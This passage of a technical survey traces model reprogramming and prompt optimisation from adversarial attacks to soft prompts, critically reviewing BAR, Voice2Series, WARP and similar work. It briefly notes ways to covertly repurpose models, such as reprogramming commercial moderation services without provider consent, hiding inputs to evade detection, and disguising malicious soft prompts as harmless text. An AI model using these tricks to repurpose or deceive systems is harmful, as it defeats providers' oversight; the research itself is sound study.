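Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found 208 such prompts, each ten tokens long, that each made the model Pythia-6.9B produce one particular continuation. They then deleted and replaced tokens one at a time. About 20% of the tokens could be deleted without changing the output, probably because the search has to fill a fixed number of slots. The last token almost always mattered, and it often led naturally into the text that followed. Some of the other tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, while others worked as keywords with only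 a few possible substitutes, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Since each prompt produced a single continuation, these findings may not apply fully to prompts that have to work for a whole task.

### Language models as prompt writers

Rakotonirina and colleagues call the search for unreadable task prompts "somewhat obsolete", because newer models respond well to ordinary instructions. They think such prompts are still a concern mainly because attackers use them, including against chat models with safety training. For useful tasks, many researchers now have a language model write the prompt.

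*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. It runs a basic prompt on training examples and collects the ones the model gets wrong. A language model receives the current prompt and these failures, then writes several revised versions. The version with the highest accuracy on separate validation examples goes into the next round, for at most three rounds. Like AutoPrompt, the procedure repeatedly proposes and tests changes, but it uses a language model's suggestions instead of the gradient. It therefore works with black-box access and produces prompts that people can read.

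Some of these methods kept the vocabulary of gradients. Pryzant and colleagues named their 2023 optimiser after "gradient descent", in quotation marks, although its "gradients" are written criticisms of a prompt. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) rejects the comparison in its title. Unlike the gradients Ebrahimi and colleagues used, written criticisms don't provide numerical estimates for ranking every possible swap after one backward pass.

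None of the newer optimisers is best for every model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) compared six of them on chess puzzles with eight models. GEPA, which evolves a pool of prompts, had the highest median gain and raised average accuracy for six of the eight models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below Luna and Muse at first but above both once it had an optimised prompt, while the weakest models remained far behind even when they improved. These results come from one kind of puzzle and about $800 of computation, so the optimisers could easily rank differently on other tasks. The change in the models' ranking supports the concern behind AutoPrompt that a test with one fixed prompt partly measures how well the prompt happens to suit each model.

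## 2020–2026: Reprogramming across medical images, sound, text and proteins

Elsayed and colleagues discussed transfer learning mainly to explain their attack, but Tsai, Chen and Ho made it the goal in *Transfer Learning without Knowing* (2020). They asked whether a researcher with few labelled examples could reuse an image classifier without changing it or seeing inside it. They applied their method, black-box adversarial reprogramming (BAR), to medical diagnosis. Over the next few years, other researchers reprogrammed image classifiers to process DNA, speech models to process sensor readings and English language models to process proteins.

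### Medical images

BAR keeps the learned frame of the 2018 method and maps several ImageNet classes to each diagnosis. It replaces backpropagation with zeroth-order optimisation, averaging gradient estimates from q random changes to the program at each step. Each image in a batch therefore takes q + 1 queries, one with the current program and q with altered ones. The main experiments used q from 25 to 65.

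The autism task used brain scans of 503 people with autism and 531 without. Each scan becomes a 200-by-200 picture of how strongly activity in different brain regions is correlated, which sits in the middle of the frame. Chen's autism example comes from this experiment. In the diabetic retinopathy task, the model grades retinal damage on five levels. Tsai and colleagues had 5,400 photographs and kept 2,400 for testing. The melanoma task covers seven types of skin lesion, with 7,800 training images and 780 test images.

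The table gives accuracies for ResNet 50. White-box reprogramming uses the true gradient. The last column lists the best earlier results that Tsai and colleagues cite. For retinopathy and melanoma, those earlier methods also used specially designed data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

| Test accuracy (%) | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | White-box reprogramming | BAR | Best earlier result |
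|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 51.55 | 52.88 | 72.99 | 70.33 | 69.40 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 73.44 | 76.63 | 80.48 | 79.33 | 81.36 |
| Melanoma | 72.10 | 76.90 | 82.05 | 81.71 | 78.65 |

BAR lost less than three points by working without gradients, which is impressive for a program with so many values. Its lead over fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the fine-tuned networks may have been badly trained. Tsai and colleagues trained them for 50 passes through the data, or about 1,500 steps on the autism data, with a learning rate of 0.00001. Their optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so few weights could have moved by much more than 0.015. On melanoma, fine-tuning Inception V3 and DenseNet 121 gave worse results than training them from scratch. About 70% of the original melanoma images belonged to one type. If the test images had the same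 imbalance, always naming that type would have scored about 70%, close to what the networks trained from scratch achieved.

The two earlier autism methods had reached 65.4% and 69.4% accuracy, so the fine-tuned networks missed much of what could be learned from such scans. BAR beat the better of these methods by 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.4 points for an accuracy near 70% measured on 1,034 people. BAR seems to match specialised methods on this task, but a better-tuned baseline could easily shrink its 17-point lead over fine-tuning.

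### Reprogramming a commercial service

Tsai and colleagues then reprogrammed models that they actually couldn't inspect. They used two services from Clarifai, an image-recognition company, one that detected pornography and another that sorted images into "safe" and four kinds of objectionable content. They also reprogrammed a traffic-sign classifier that they had made with Microsoft's Custom Vision, a service that trains a classifier on a customer's images without revealing the model.

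| Original task | New task | Queries | Cost | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography detection, 2 labels | Autism | 24,000 | $23.20 | 65.70 |
| Content moderation, 5 labels | Autism | 23,800 | $23.04 | 67.32 |
| Content moderation, 5 labels | Retinopathy | 26,400 | $31.68 | 72.75 |
| Traffic signs, 43 labels | Autism | 10,230 | $20.46 | 67.80 |

The last row corresponds to a single pass through the 930 training scans with q = 10, since 930 × 11 = 10,230. With q = 1, the cost fell to $3.72 but the accuracy was 48.15%, no better than guessing. With q = 5, it was 62.34% for $11.16. (For q = 10, the paper's text gives 69.15% instead of the 67.80% in its table.)

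These autism tests used only 104 scans, so the standard error is about 4.6 points and the differences between the three services mean little, though all three beat guessing. The retinopathy result is less encouraging because it is slightly worse than that of the ResNet 50 that Tsai and colleagues had trained from scratch, although that network had twice as many training images.

Elsayed and colleagues needed a model's weights to learn a program. Here an ordinary customer could learn one for about $20, using only the confidence scores the services returned. This customer paid for each query and had a benign purpose, but a customer who wanted to solve captchas could send the same kind of framed images.

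### The name "model reprogramming"

Chen, one of BAR's inventors, published his review in February 2022 and dropped "adversarial" from the method's name, calling it "model reprogramming". A revision of *Voice2Series* (Yang, Tsai and Chen, 2021), dated a month earlier, had already used the term. The review made it the name of a general framework that originated in the attack. Chen acknowledges that an attacker could repurpose a model without its provider noticing, and he calls the accuracy of the 2018 demonstrations mediocre.

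Chen also recommends reprogramming to people who have no suitable model to fine-tune, which is the best reason to reprogram a model for a different kind of data. Researchers have trained good models on large collections of photographs and speech, but many scientific and industrial measurements have nothing comparable. The uses Chen lists include reprogramming an image classifier to detect fraud in financial transactions and a graph network to recognise three-dimensional objects.

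Chen also suggests dividing the work between a server, which would hold the large frozen model, and a user's device, which would hold the input and output maps. The provider would then never need to change its model for any user. The attack uses the same setup, but without the provider's consent.

According to the review, reprogramming outperforms both transfer learning and training from scratch in many applications. As with BAR, the strength of this claim depends on the baselines.

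### Text and DNA as pictures

In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) used image classifiers to classify text. Their program is a lookup table that holds one small square picture for each token. To classify a text, the input map lays the squares for its tokens side by side in an image of 384 by 384 pixels, which fits 576 squares of 16 by 16 pixels in rows of 24. Shorter sequences get larger squares. By their rule, a DNA sequence of 60 bases gets squares of 48 by 48 pixels, in eight rows of eight with a few places left for padding.

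Gradient descent adjusts the pixels of every square in the table while the classifier stays frozen. A token has the same square wherever it occurs, so only the squares' positions encode the order of the tokens. The output map assigns ten ImageNet classes to each new label and uses the highest of their scores. After training, the user needs only the classifier's top label, not its probabilities.

Neekhara and colleagues tested this on four text datasets and two DNA datasets. Yelp and IMDB reviews are labeled positive or negative, while AG News and DBPedia texts are labeled by topic. The splice task is to find the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The H3 task is to predict whether a stretch of 500 bases wraps around a particular protein. For comparison, they trained simple classifiers based on token frequencies, a small recurrent network and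 a small convolutional network from scratch. The table shows the better result of each kind and the result for EfficientNet, one of the four image models they reprogrammed.

| Task | Training examples | Token frequencies (%) | Small neural network (%) | Reprogrammed EfficientNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 560,000 | 92.93 | 95.94 | 93.47 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 88.52 | 90.02 | 87.26 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 90.92 | 92.09 | 90.46 |
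| DBPedia | 560,000 | 97.16 | 98.09 | 96.77 |
| Splice | 2,700 | 72.24 | 93.26 | 92.04 |
| H3 | 13,468 | 78.89 | 86.84 | 80.16 |

EfficientNet scored lower than the small networks on all six tasks. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches much as a language model processes tokens, did better on DNA. It reached 95.31% on splice detection, two points above the small recurrent network, and 82.57% on H3, four points below it. The splice test has 490 sequences, so the two-point lead amounts to about ten sequences.

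Neekhara and colleagues also reprogrammed networks with random weights. On IMDB, an untrained vision transformer was the most accurate of all the reprogrammed models, so training on photographs can't explain that result. A likely reason is that a review's sentiment depends mostly on which words it contains, and a lookup table can learn how positive each word is. In another test, the researchers removed the image model and kept only the average of the token squares and a linear layer. They report that this worked well on some tasks.

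Training mattered more for DNA, where the order of the bases carries the information. On splice detection, ResNet 50 scored 94.48% with trained weights and 48.57% with random ones. But Inception V3 reached 91.22% untrained, compared with 95.10% trained. Elsayed and colleagues found a similar exception, in which one of their six untrained networks classified digits almost as well as its trained version.

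Neekhara and colleagues avoided Chen's condition that the new task have no more classes than the old one. They replaced the fixed assignment of labels with a trained linear layer that takes the classifier's probabilities as input. With the probabilities of only three ImageNet classes, the vision transformer sorted DBPedia texts into 14 topics with 96.34% accuracy, and with ten classes it reached 98.01%. However, the user needs those probabilities for every text, and the linear layer does more of the classification than a fixed assignment would.

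Neekhara and colleagues also hid text in a photograph by limiting the change at each pixel to a tenth of the range from black to white. The vision transformer still scored 95.10% on splice detection, but its accuracy on H3 fell to 76.62%. A provider that looked only for unnatural frames or mosaics would miss such inputs.

### Time series as speech

Speech recordings are time series, or sequences of measurements of one quantity, so Yang and colleagues tried to classify other time series, such as heartbeats and engine noise, with a frozen model that recognises spoken commands. The model has about 200,000 weights and takes one-second recordings of about 16,000 values each. The program has one learned value for each position in the recording. The input map places between one and ten copies of the new series in an otherwise empty recording and adds the program. Ten copies of a series of 24 electricity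 readings, for example, take up 240 of the roughly 16,000 positions.

In the 2018 method, a mask keeps the program away from the new data. Yang and colleagues describe the same arrangement, but according to their code page, *Voice2Series-Reprogramming*, the training script doesn't apply the mask, so the program overlaps the series. The page also states that the mask makes little difference to the results.

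Voice2Series tested its method on 30 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series, some with as few as 20 training examples. Compared with the best published result from any method on each dataset, it was better on 13, equal on 6 and worse on 11. Its average accuracy was 89.37%, compared with 88.02% for the published results. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The original abstract claimed better or equal results on 22 of 31 datasets.

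Four of the remaining wins look odd because every model that Yang and colleagues tested scored exactly 100% on those datasets (FordA, FordB, Lightning2 and Wafer). Even a fine-tuned version of the speech model did so, though it averaged 57.57% over all 30 datasets and scored 9.52% on a task with seven classes, which is worse than guessing. A user complained in Ecosyste.ms' *huckiyang/voice2series-reprogramming issues and pull requests* that the published code reached only 93% on FordA. Something may have been wrong with these four tests. Without them, Voice2Series' average lead shrinks from about 1.4 points to 0.7, and most of that remaining lead comes from one dataset of worm movements, where it scored 98.7% and the best earlier method scored 83.12%.

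Matching the best method for each dataset with a single small speech model would still be a good result. *ChorusTIC* (2026) reports accuracies for eleven newer methods on some of the same datasets. They range from 71.2% to 82.6% on Earthquakes, where Voice2Series reached 78.4%; from 70.1% to 83.5% on SmallKitchenAppliances, where it reached 83.5%; and from 87.8% to 94.6% on ECG5000, where it reached 94.0%. If both papers split the data the same way, the reprogrammed speech model remains competitive on these three datasets.

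The frozen model's contribution depended on the sounds used in its original training. The same model averaged 89.37% after training on 105,000 spoken commands, 84.48% after 2,000 clips of environmental sounds, and 80.68% after two million clips of general sounds. Yang and colleagues suggest that the speech clips worked best because they are short.

Reprogramming can also improve a model's performance on the task it was trained for. *Hot-fixing wake word recognition for end-to-end ASR via neural model reprogramming* describes adding a trainable sequence in front of the speech features so that a speech recogniser better detects a target word, such as the one that activates a voice assistant. The sequence closely resembles a soft prompt in a language model.

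### A bound on the error

Yang and colleagues also tried to explain why a model trained on speech can classify other data. They give an upper limit for its average error on the new task:

error on the new task ≤ ε + 2√K · W

The error for one input is the distance between the model's list of class probabilities and the correct list, which has a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. This distance can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. The first term, ε, is the model's average error on its original task, so a better speech model lowers the limit. K is the number of classes in the original task.

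W measures how differently the model responds to the two kinds of data. For each input, the model computes a list of scores that it then turns into probabilities. If each list is treated as a point, the original recordings form one cloud and the reprogrammed series another. W is the Wasserstein distance between the clouds, the smallest average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. The program lowers the limit if it makes the model respond to heartbeats the way it responds to speech.

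The proof compares a reprogrammed input x′ with an original recording x. If y is the correct list of probabilities, the triangle inequality gives

‖f(x′) − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − y‖

The last term is the model's error on the original recording, which averages ε. The other term on the right is the difference between the model's two outputs, which Yang and colleagues show averages at most 2√K · W.

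This argument has a gap. The proof draws x and x′ independently but uses the same y for both, so it assumes that the recording's label is the one that stands for the new input's correct answer. W doesn't depend on labels. Suppose "yes" stands for a healthy heartbeat and "no" for an unhealthy one. If the program made healthy heartbeats look like "no" and unhealthy ones like "yes", the two clouds could coincide and W would be zero, yet every answer would be wrong. The bound also requires that matching classes end up together.

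Even with that condition, the limit guarantees nothing in these experiments. The speech dataset has 35 classes, so 2√35 is about 11.8. Yang and colleagues approximate W with a related distance that is easier to compute, and its average for their best model is 1.829. The second term is then about 21.6, far above the largest possible error of 1.41. The distance would have to drop below about 0.1 for the limit to be useful.

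The distance is much more useful for comparing models. Yang and colleagues measured it for seven sound models and averaged their accuracies over the 30 datasets:

| Frozen model | Weights (millions) | Average distance | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 0.2 | 1.829 | 89.37 |
| Attention network with U-Net | 0.3 | 1.873 | 87.36 |
| ResNet | 1 | 1.894 | 87.01 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 1 | 1.901 | 86.21 |
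| VGGish | 62 | 4.716 | 67.00 |
| VGGish, first trained on general sounds | 62 | 4.956 | 62.83 |
| OpenL3 | 4.7 | 5.305 | 60.34 |

Ranking the models by distance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Accuracy on the original speech task predicts the ranking much less well, since the temporal convolutional network was the most accurate on that task but came fourth after reprogramming. Model size didn't help either. On one dataset, the distance also fell during training as the test loss fell. This is modest evidence because there are only seven models, in two clear groups, but it supports the idea that a program works by moving new data to where the model can already tell inputs apart.

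Chen also describes an explanation by Zheng and colleagues based on the input gradient. Each example shifts the shared program in the direction that would lower that example's loss. The program improves quickly when these directions are similar, and a larger input gives the program more adjustable values.

### Proteins as English

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. English language models have no suitable embeddings for these letters as amino acids. Vinod, Chen and Das found a way to build them from the embeddings the model already has, and Chen describes the method in his review. A technique called dictionary learning expresses the vector for each new token as a weighted sum of a few English token vectors. In symbols, the vector for an amino acid a is approximately

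θ₁e₁ + θ₂e₂ + … + θₙeₙ

where e₁ to eₙ are the vectors of the English tokens and most of the weights θ are zero. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to improve the answers on the new task, together with a trained output map. The English model itself stays frozen.

The program here is a translation table, as in Neekhara and colleagues' work, but each entry must be a mixture of English word vectors instead of a freely chosen picture. This keeps the new tokens close to inputs the model can already process. The English words in the mixture don't have to be related to biology.

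Vinod and colleagues used BERT and a recurrent network to predict whether molecules are toxic and whether short protein fragments kill microbes. Chen reports that this worked better than training from scratch when data were scarce, but he gives no accuracies or costs. He also mentions that Melnyk and colleagues extended the method from classifying proteins to generating them. They reprogrammed BERT to fill in missing parts of antibodies, aiming for varied sequences. Some transfer from English is plausible because grammar and protein structure both involve relations between distant parts of a sequence. However, a comparison with training from scratch doesn't show how much BERT's knowledge of English contributes. Measuring that would require repeating the experiment with random weights, as Neekhara and colleagues did for images.

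### Forecasting with language models

*Time-LLM* (2023) applied reprogramming to forecasting, where the output is a series of future values instead of a class. The language model stays frozen. The input map turns a time series into what the paper calls text prototype representations, which are meant to be closer to the word vectors the model normally receives. A written prompt adds instructions and expert knowledge about the data. For electricity use, it could mention that demand rises in the evening.

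The paper describes forecasting as another language task that an off-the-shelf model can handle. It claims consistently better results than the best earlier forecasting models, especially with few or no training examples. Its claims go further than those about proteins or spoken commands, because it attributes a language model's numerical predictions to the model's ability to reason.

The trained parts around a language model might be able to forecast without it, so good forecasts don't prove that the language model is responsible. Researchers can check this with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part of a system and measure the system's performance again. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) used ablations to test forecasters built on language models and concluded that training on language isn't necessary for forecasting.

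This contradicts Time-LLM's explanation for its accuracy more than the accuracy itself. A forecaster can be very accurate even if a component that needs less compute could do most of what its language model does. The reprogrammed image classifiers had the same problem with film reviews, where a network that had never been trained on photographs did best. Voice2Series gives better evidence that pretraining matters, because its accuracy varied by almost nine points depending on which sounds its model had been trained on.

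A language model might still help with forecasting when its written prompt contains information that the numbers lack, such as the date of a planned factory closure. Testing this would require comparing its forecasts with and without that information, and giving the same information to a small forecasting model in another form.

### Small models at equal cost

Neekhara and colleagues sensibly say that there would be no point in reprogramming if someone could train an equally good classifier from scratch that needed less computation to run than the program. For a sequence of 500 tokens on an ordinary processor, looking up the squares took 7.9 milliseconds, not counting the time to run the image classifier, while the small recurrent network took 161.5 milliseconds.

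Whether reprogramming is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on who pays for the classifier. The vision transformer that did best on splice detection has 87 million weights, and training the program could take 400,000 forward and backward passes through it. Two extra points of accuracy over a small recurrent network probably don't justify the expense for someone who has to pay for all this. Someone who can use another party's model for free avoids nearly all of the running cost. Chen uses the number of trained values to show how economical reprogramming is, but that number also leaves out the frozen model.

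Voice2Series comes closest to beating small models at equal compute. Its frozen model is small, and learning and tuning a program took about 40 minutes per dataset. Yang and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage over a convolutional network trained from scratch (p = 0.0011). The test covered all 30 datasets, including the four with suspicious perfect scores, so it needs repeating without those four. Yang and colleagues also didn't give the two methods the same amount of compute.

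The case for reprogramming models across the other domains is weaker. BAR's networks trained from scratch were as large as the ones it reprogrammed, so the comparison provides little evidence about small models. In its best comparison with a specialised method, the two performed about equally. Protein reprogramming may beat training from scratch when labelled data are scarce, but Chen's account leaves unclear whether it does so at equal cost. For forecasting, the ablations suggest that a user could leave out the language model's training on text, by far the most expensive part of making it.

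## 2021: WARP turns reprogramming into a method for language tasks

WARP combines the learned border of the 2018 attack with AutoPrompt's fill-in-the-blank prompts. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that adversarial reprogramming inspired the method, and they reprint a picture of a framed digit from the attack paper. They leave the embeddings of the original text unchanged, and they explain this by analogy with Elsayed and colleagues, who changed only the padding around the digits. Although the name keeps the word "adversarial", WARP has no adversary, because the person who learns the prompt has the model's weights and wants the model to do a useful task.

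Hambardzumyan and colleagues also thought that reprogramming made more sense for language than for images. It isn't obvious why surrounding digits with a particular pattern should let a photograph classifier recognize them. A language model, however, receives instructions and data in the same form, and many tasks can be restated as predicting a missing word. Multilingual translation systems had already used special input tokens to select the output language, but they were trained with those tokens. WARP instead searches for vectors that steer a model trained without them.

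### Prompt vectors and class vectors

Most of the experiments use a frozen RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights and embeddings of 1,024 numbers. For a film review, WARP places learned prompt vectors before and after the embeddings of the text and adds a mask token, which marks the position of a missing word. For a pair of sentences, it places the mask between the two and prompt vectors before, between and after them.

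RoBERTa computes a vector h at the masked position. Normally it then takes the dot product of h with the embedding of every word in its vocabulary, and a larger product makes that word more probable. WARP replaces the vocabulary with one learned vector per class. If v_y is the vector for class y, the probability of that class for a text x is

P(y | x) = exp(v_y · h) / Σ exp(v_c · h)

where the sum runs over all classes c, and h depends on both the text and the prompt vectors. Each class vector works like the embedding of an invented word, such as one that means "positive review". Training adjusts the prompt vectors and class vectors together to minimise the average of

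−log P(y | x)

over the labelled examples. (The published formula maximises this quantity, which must be a misprint because it would reward wrong answers.)

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with (1, 0.5) for "positive" and (−1, 0) for "negative". If a positive review gives h = (0, 1), the scores are 0.5 and 0, so the probability of "positive" is 62%. A better prompt might change h to (2, 1), which gives scores of 2.5 and −2 and a probability of 99%. Training could also raise the probability by changing the class vectors instead of h.

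In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) use the term "verbalizer" for the part of a prompting method that assigns a word to each label. For sentence pairs, their verbalizer uses "yes" if the second sentence follows from the first, "no" if the two disagree, and "maybe" otherwise. The verbalizer is an output map, and WARP learns it by gradient descent, whereas Shin and colleagues had searched for words.

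With 20 prompt vectors and three classes, the number of trained values is

(20 + 3) × 1,024 = 23,552

or about one for every 15,000 weights in RoBERTa. Learning them still requires white-box access. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that a pass through the training data took between a third and two-fifths of the time that fine-tuning needed.

### Results on GLUE

GLUE is a collection of nine language tests with a public leaderboard. WARP scored 81.6 on it with fewer than 25,000 trained values per task, compared with 88.1 for fully fine-tuned RoBERTa. Hambardzumyan and colleagues emphasise that WARP beat every other entry that trained fewer than 25 million values.

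RoBERTa contributed a lot to that record. One rival used adapters, small trainable layers inserted into a frozen network, and scored 80.2, but it was built on BERT, an older model that scored only 80.5 even with all its weights fine-tuned. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared the methods on RoBERTa, using GLUE's development data, adapters averaged 88.3 and WARP 86.4, though WARP trained less than a hundredth as many values.

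The score of 86.4 also depends on how training started for three of the smaller tasks. It began from the vectors learned on MNLI, a collection of almost 400,000 sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. This raised accuracy on the inference test RTE from 75.8% to 86.3%. RoBERTa's developers had used the same approach when fine-tuning, so it doesn't make the comparison with them unfair.

The next table shows development scores without the head start. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The score is a correlation, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. The averages cover eight tasks.

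| Method on RoBERTa | Trained values | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | CoLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARP, class vectors only | up to 3,072 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 72.2 | 32.8 | 72.4 |
| WARP, 1 prompt vector | up to 4,096 | 93.8 | 83.9 | 72.6 | 46.1 | 78.8 |
| WARP, 4 prompt vectors | up to 7,168 | 95.9 | 86.9 | 68.2 | 56.0 | 80.4 |
| WARP, 8 prompt vectors | under 11,000 | 95.4 | 87.6 | 72.9 | 57.4 | 82.1 |
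| WARP, 20 prompt vectors | under 25,000 | 96.0 | 88.2 | 75.8 | 60.6 | 84.8 |
| Adapters | 3 million | 96.3 | 90.4 | 83.4 | 67.4 | 88.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 355 million | 96.4 | 90.2 | 86.6 | 68.0 | 88.9 |

The first row separates the effect of the output map from that of the program. Class vectors alone classify nearly 90% of the film reviews in SST-2 correctly, so the program adds only six points. On MNLI the program adds 17 points, 13 of them from a single prompt vector. Longer prompts usually help, though results on RTE, which has only 2,490 training examples, don't improve steadily.

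CoLA was one of WARP's weakest tasks. WARP scored 53.9 on the test server, compared with 67.8 for fine-tuned RoBERTa and 59.2 for adapters on the older BERT. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that grammaticality is hard to turn into a question about a missing word. Their explanation is plausible, since a blank after an ungrammatical sentence has no natural filler that would identify the error. It also fits with *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which draws on later theory to say that soft prompts can teach a frozen model a task only if the task is not too different from those in its original training.

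### Learning from 32 examples

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tried WARP on two inference tests, RTE and CB, with 32 labelled examples per task, and compared it with GPT-3, PET and iPET. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, received the examples in its input and wasn't trained on them. Schick and Schütze's PET fine-tunes all the weights of ALBERT, a model about 785 times smaller than GPT-3, on hand-written fill-in-the-blank questions. The fine-tuned models then label up to 20,000 unlabelled texts, which are used to train a final classifier. In iPET, several generations of models label data for one another.

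WARP also used ALBERT, but it trained only 1,024 values per model and used no unlabelled texts. The reported scores come from a majority vote of 20 such models.

| Method | CB, F1 | CB, accuracy (%) | RTE, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 52.0 | 75.6 | 69.0 |
| PET | 60.2 | 87.2 | 67.2 |
| iPET | 79.9 | 88.8 | 70.8 |
| WARP | 70.2 | 82.4 | 69.1 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues claim that WARP outperforms GPT-3 on both tasks. It clearly does on CB, but the 0.1-point difference on RTE is a tie, and GPT-3 was ahead on the RTE development data by 72.9% to 71.8%. PET was more accurate than WARP on CB but had a lower F1 score, which here weights all labels equally, however rare they are.

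In these tests, WARP's prompt vectors began as the embeddings of a hand-written template and its class vectors as the embeddings of chosen words, so training on the 32 examples only had to refine a prompt that already made sense. For RTE, WARP used "instead" as the word for "does not follow", where Schick and Schütze used "no". With so little data, this choice could easily affect the result.

Class vectors do much worse without a good starting point. In *Prototypical Verbalizer for Prompt-based Few-shot Tuning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) gave WARP's class vectors random starting values and trained them together with all of RoBERTa's weights to sort news by topic. With one example per class, accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 76.7% for hand-picked label words. With sixteen, the gap shrank to about four points (80.6% and 84.7%). Their own method, which places each class vector near the centre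 of its examples' vectors, reached 64.2% with one example per class. The experiment tests only WARP's class vectors, since the prompts were hand-written and the model wasn't frozen, but it suggests that WARP's results with 32 examples depended on people's knowledge of the tasks.

### Vectors and tokens

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), parallel work on text generation, gives the basic reason why a single WARP vector beat AutoPrompt's tokens on SST-2 (93.8% against 91.2%). A hard prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors are all embeddings of real tokens. With the same output map, the best soft prompt of a given length therefore fits the training data at least as well as the best hard prompt.

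Good vectors are also easier to find, since gradient descent can adjust them directly. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard, even for a task with only one question and one answer, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee the best vectors either, but in practice it finds good ones.

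There are also too few hard prompts to produce every possible set of answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, but there are about 10⁶⁰ ways to assign one of two labels to each of 200 texts. Yu and colleagues prove that such a limit persists even if prompts can grow with the length of the answers. Soft prompts have limits too. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) took a model trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias and tried to adapt it to a mixture of two coins. Soft prompts improved its predictions but couldn't make them optimal.

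WARP learned class vectors as well as prompt vectors, so the comparison on SST-2 doesn't isolate the effect of replacing prompt tokens with vectors. The class vectors account for most of WARP's advantage on RTE, where AutoPrompt had done little better than chance. WARP reached 72.2% on RTE without any prompt vectors, and adding 20 raised the score by less than four points.

With a few hundred training reviews or fewer, WARP and AutoPrompt did about equally well on SST-2. Many different sets of vectors fit a small sample, and it's hard to tell from the sample which will work on new reviews. There are fewer possible hard prompts, so there is less risk of finding one that fits the sample by chance. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) uses the number of possible prompts to derive a guarantee. For ten tokens and SST-2's 67,349 training examples,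 the standard formula implies, with 95% confidence, that the error on new reviews is at most 2.9 points above the training error. With 300 examples the margin is 43 points, so the small number of hard prompts can't fully explain why AutoPrompt did as well as WARP.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives tighter guarantees by using a language model to narrow down the likely prompts. This probably wouldn't help much with AutoPrompt's unreadable phrases. With WARP, Hambardzumyan and colleagues made up for a lack of data by starting from a hand-written prompt, and got very good results on SST-2 from just 100 examples. Liu and colleagues describe a similar pattern in prefix-tuning, where starting values matter more for learned vectors than for real words when data are scarce.

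### What the learned vectors resemble

To interpret the vectors, Hambardzumyan and colleagues looked up the token nearest to each. Some class vectors had neighbours that made sense, such as "defective" for negative reviews, "important" for positive reviews and "Unless" for contradiction in MNLI. Others were close to "470" or to fragments of words. None of the prompt vectors had a neighbour meaningful for its task. For film reviews, their neighbours included "charred", "smartest" and "forums".

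On CoLA, every prompt vector was still closest to the mask token it had started from. Yet the version with 20 prompt vectors scored 60.6, compared with 32.8 for class vectors alone. Some of that gain may come from having extra mask tokens in the input, but the vectors' small movements away from the mask token could also matter a good deal.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the tokens nearest to a soft prompt may not indicate what it does. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 with a penalty for distance from the embeddings of a text chosen in advance. They used 62 texts, including random sentences and instructions for unrelated tasks. On SST-2, the nearest tokens reproduced the chosen text almost perfectly, and average accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%. A soft prompt that classifies film reviews can therefore look like an instruction to do something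 else. Khashabi and colleagues warn that an attacker could use this to disguise a malicious prompt as a harmless one.

### Many tasks from one model

The best practical argument for WARP is about storage. Let M be the number of weights in the model, N the number of tasks, E the length of an embedding, C the largest number of classes per task and K the number of prompt vectors. Fine-tuning a separate copy for each task requires storing M × N values, while WARP requires

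M + N × E × (C + K)

For 1,000 three-class tasks on RoBERTa, WARP with 20 prompt vectors per task stores about 379 million values, compared with 355 billion for separately fine-tuned models. Adapters of the size used on GLUE would need about 3.4 billion. Shin and colleagues had already made a similar argument about storage for hard prompts, which take even less space.

A single batch can also mix tasks. The system attaches each task's prompt vectors to that task's texts, runs all the texts through the model together, and compares each result with the class vectors for its task. Hambardzumyan and colleagues recommend this to companies that offer machine learning as a service, which could keep one copy of a model for many customers. Sharing the model doesn't save computation in the same way, because every text still needs a full pass through the model and the prompt makes the input slightly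 longer.

Elsayed and colleagues worried about outsiders running their own programs on a provider's model. With WARP, the provider stores the programs and agrees to run them. It must also insert the prompt vectors and compare h with the class vectors.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) point out in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* that WARP's mask and learned output layer restrict it to a single output per text, and so to classification. Their own method, developed at the same time, uses neither part. Their paper cites WARP but not the 2018 attack.

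## 2021–2026: Prefix-tuning and prompt tuning

Two other methods from 2021 don't use a trained output layer as WARP does. Instead, the frozen model generates its answer as text. Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning* introduced one of these methods, and Lester and colleagues introduced the other, prompt tuning. Both train only a set of vectors placed before the text. Prefix-tuning inserts them at every layer of the network, while prompt tuning inserts them only at the first.

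### Learned vectors at every layer

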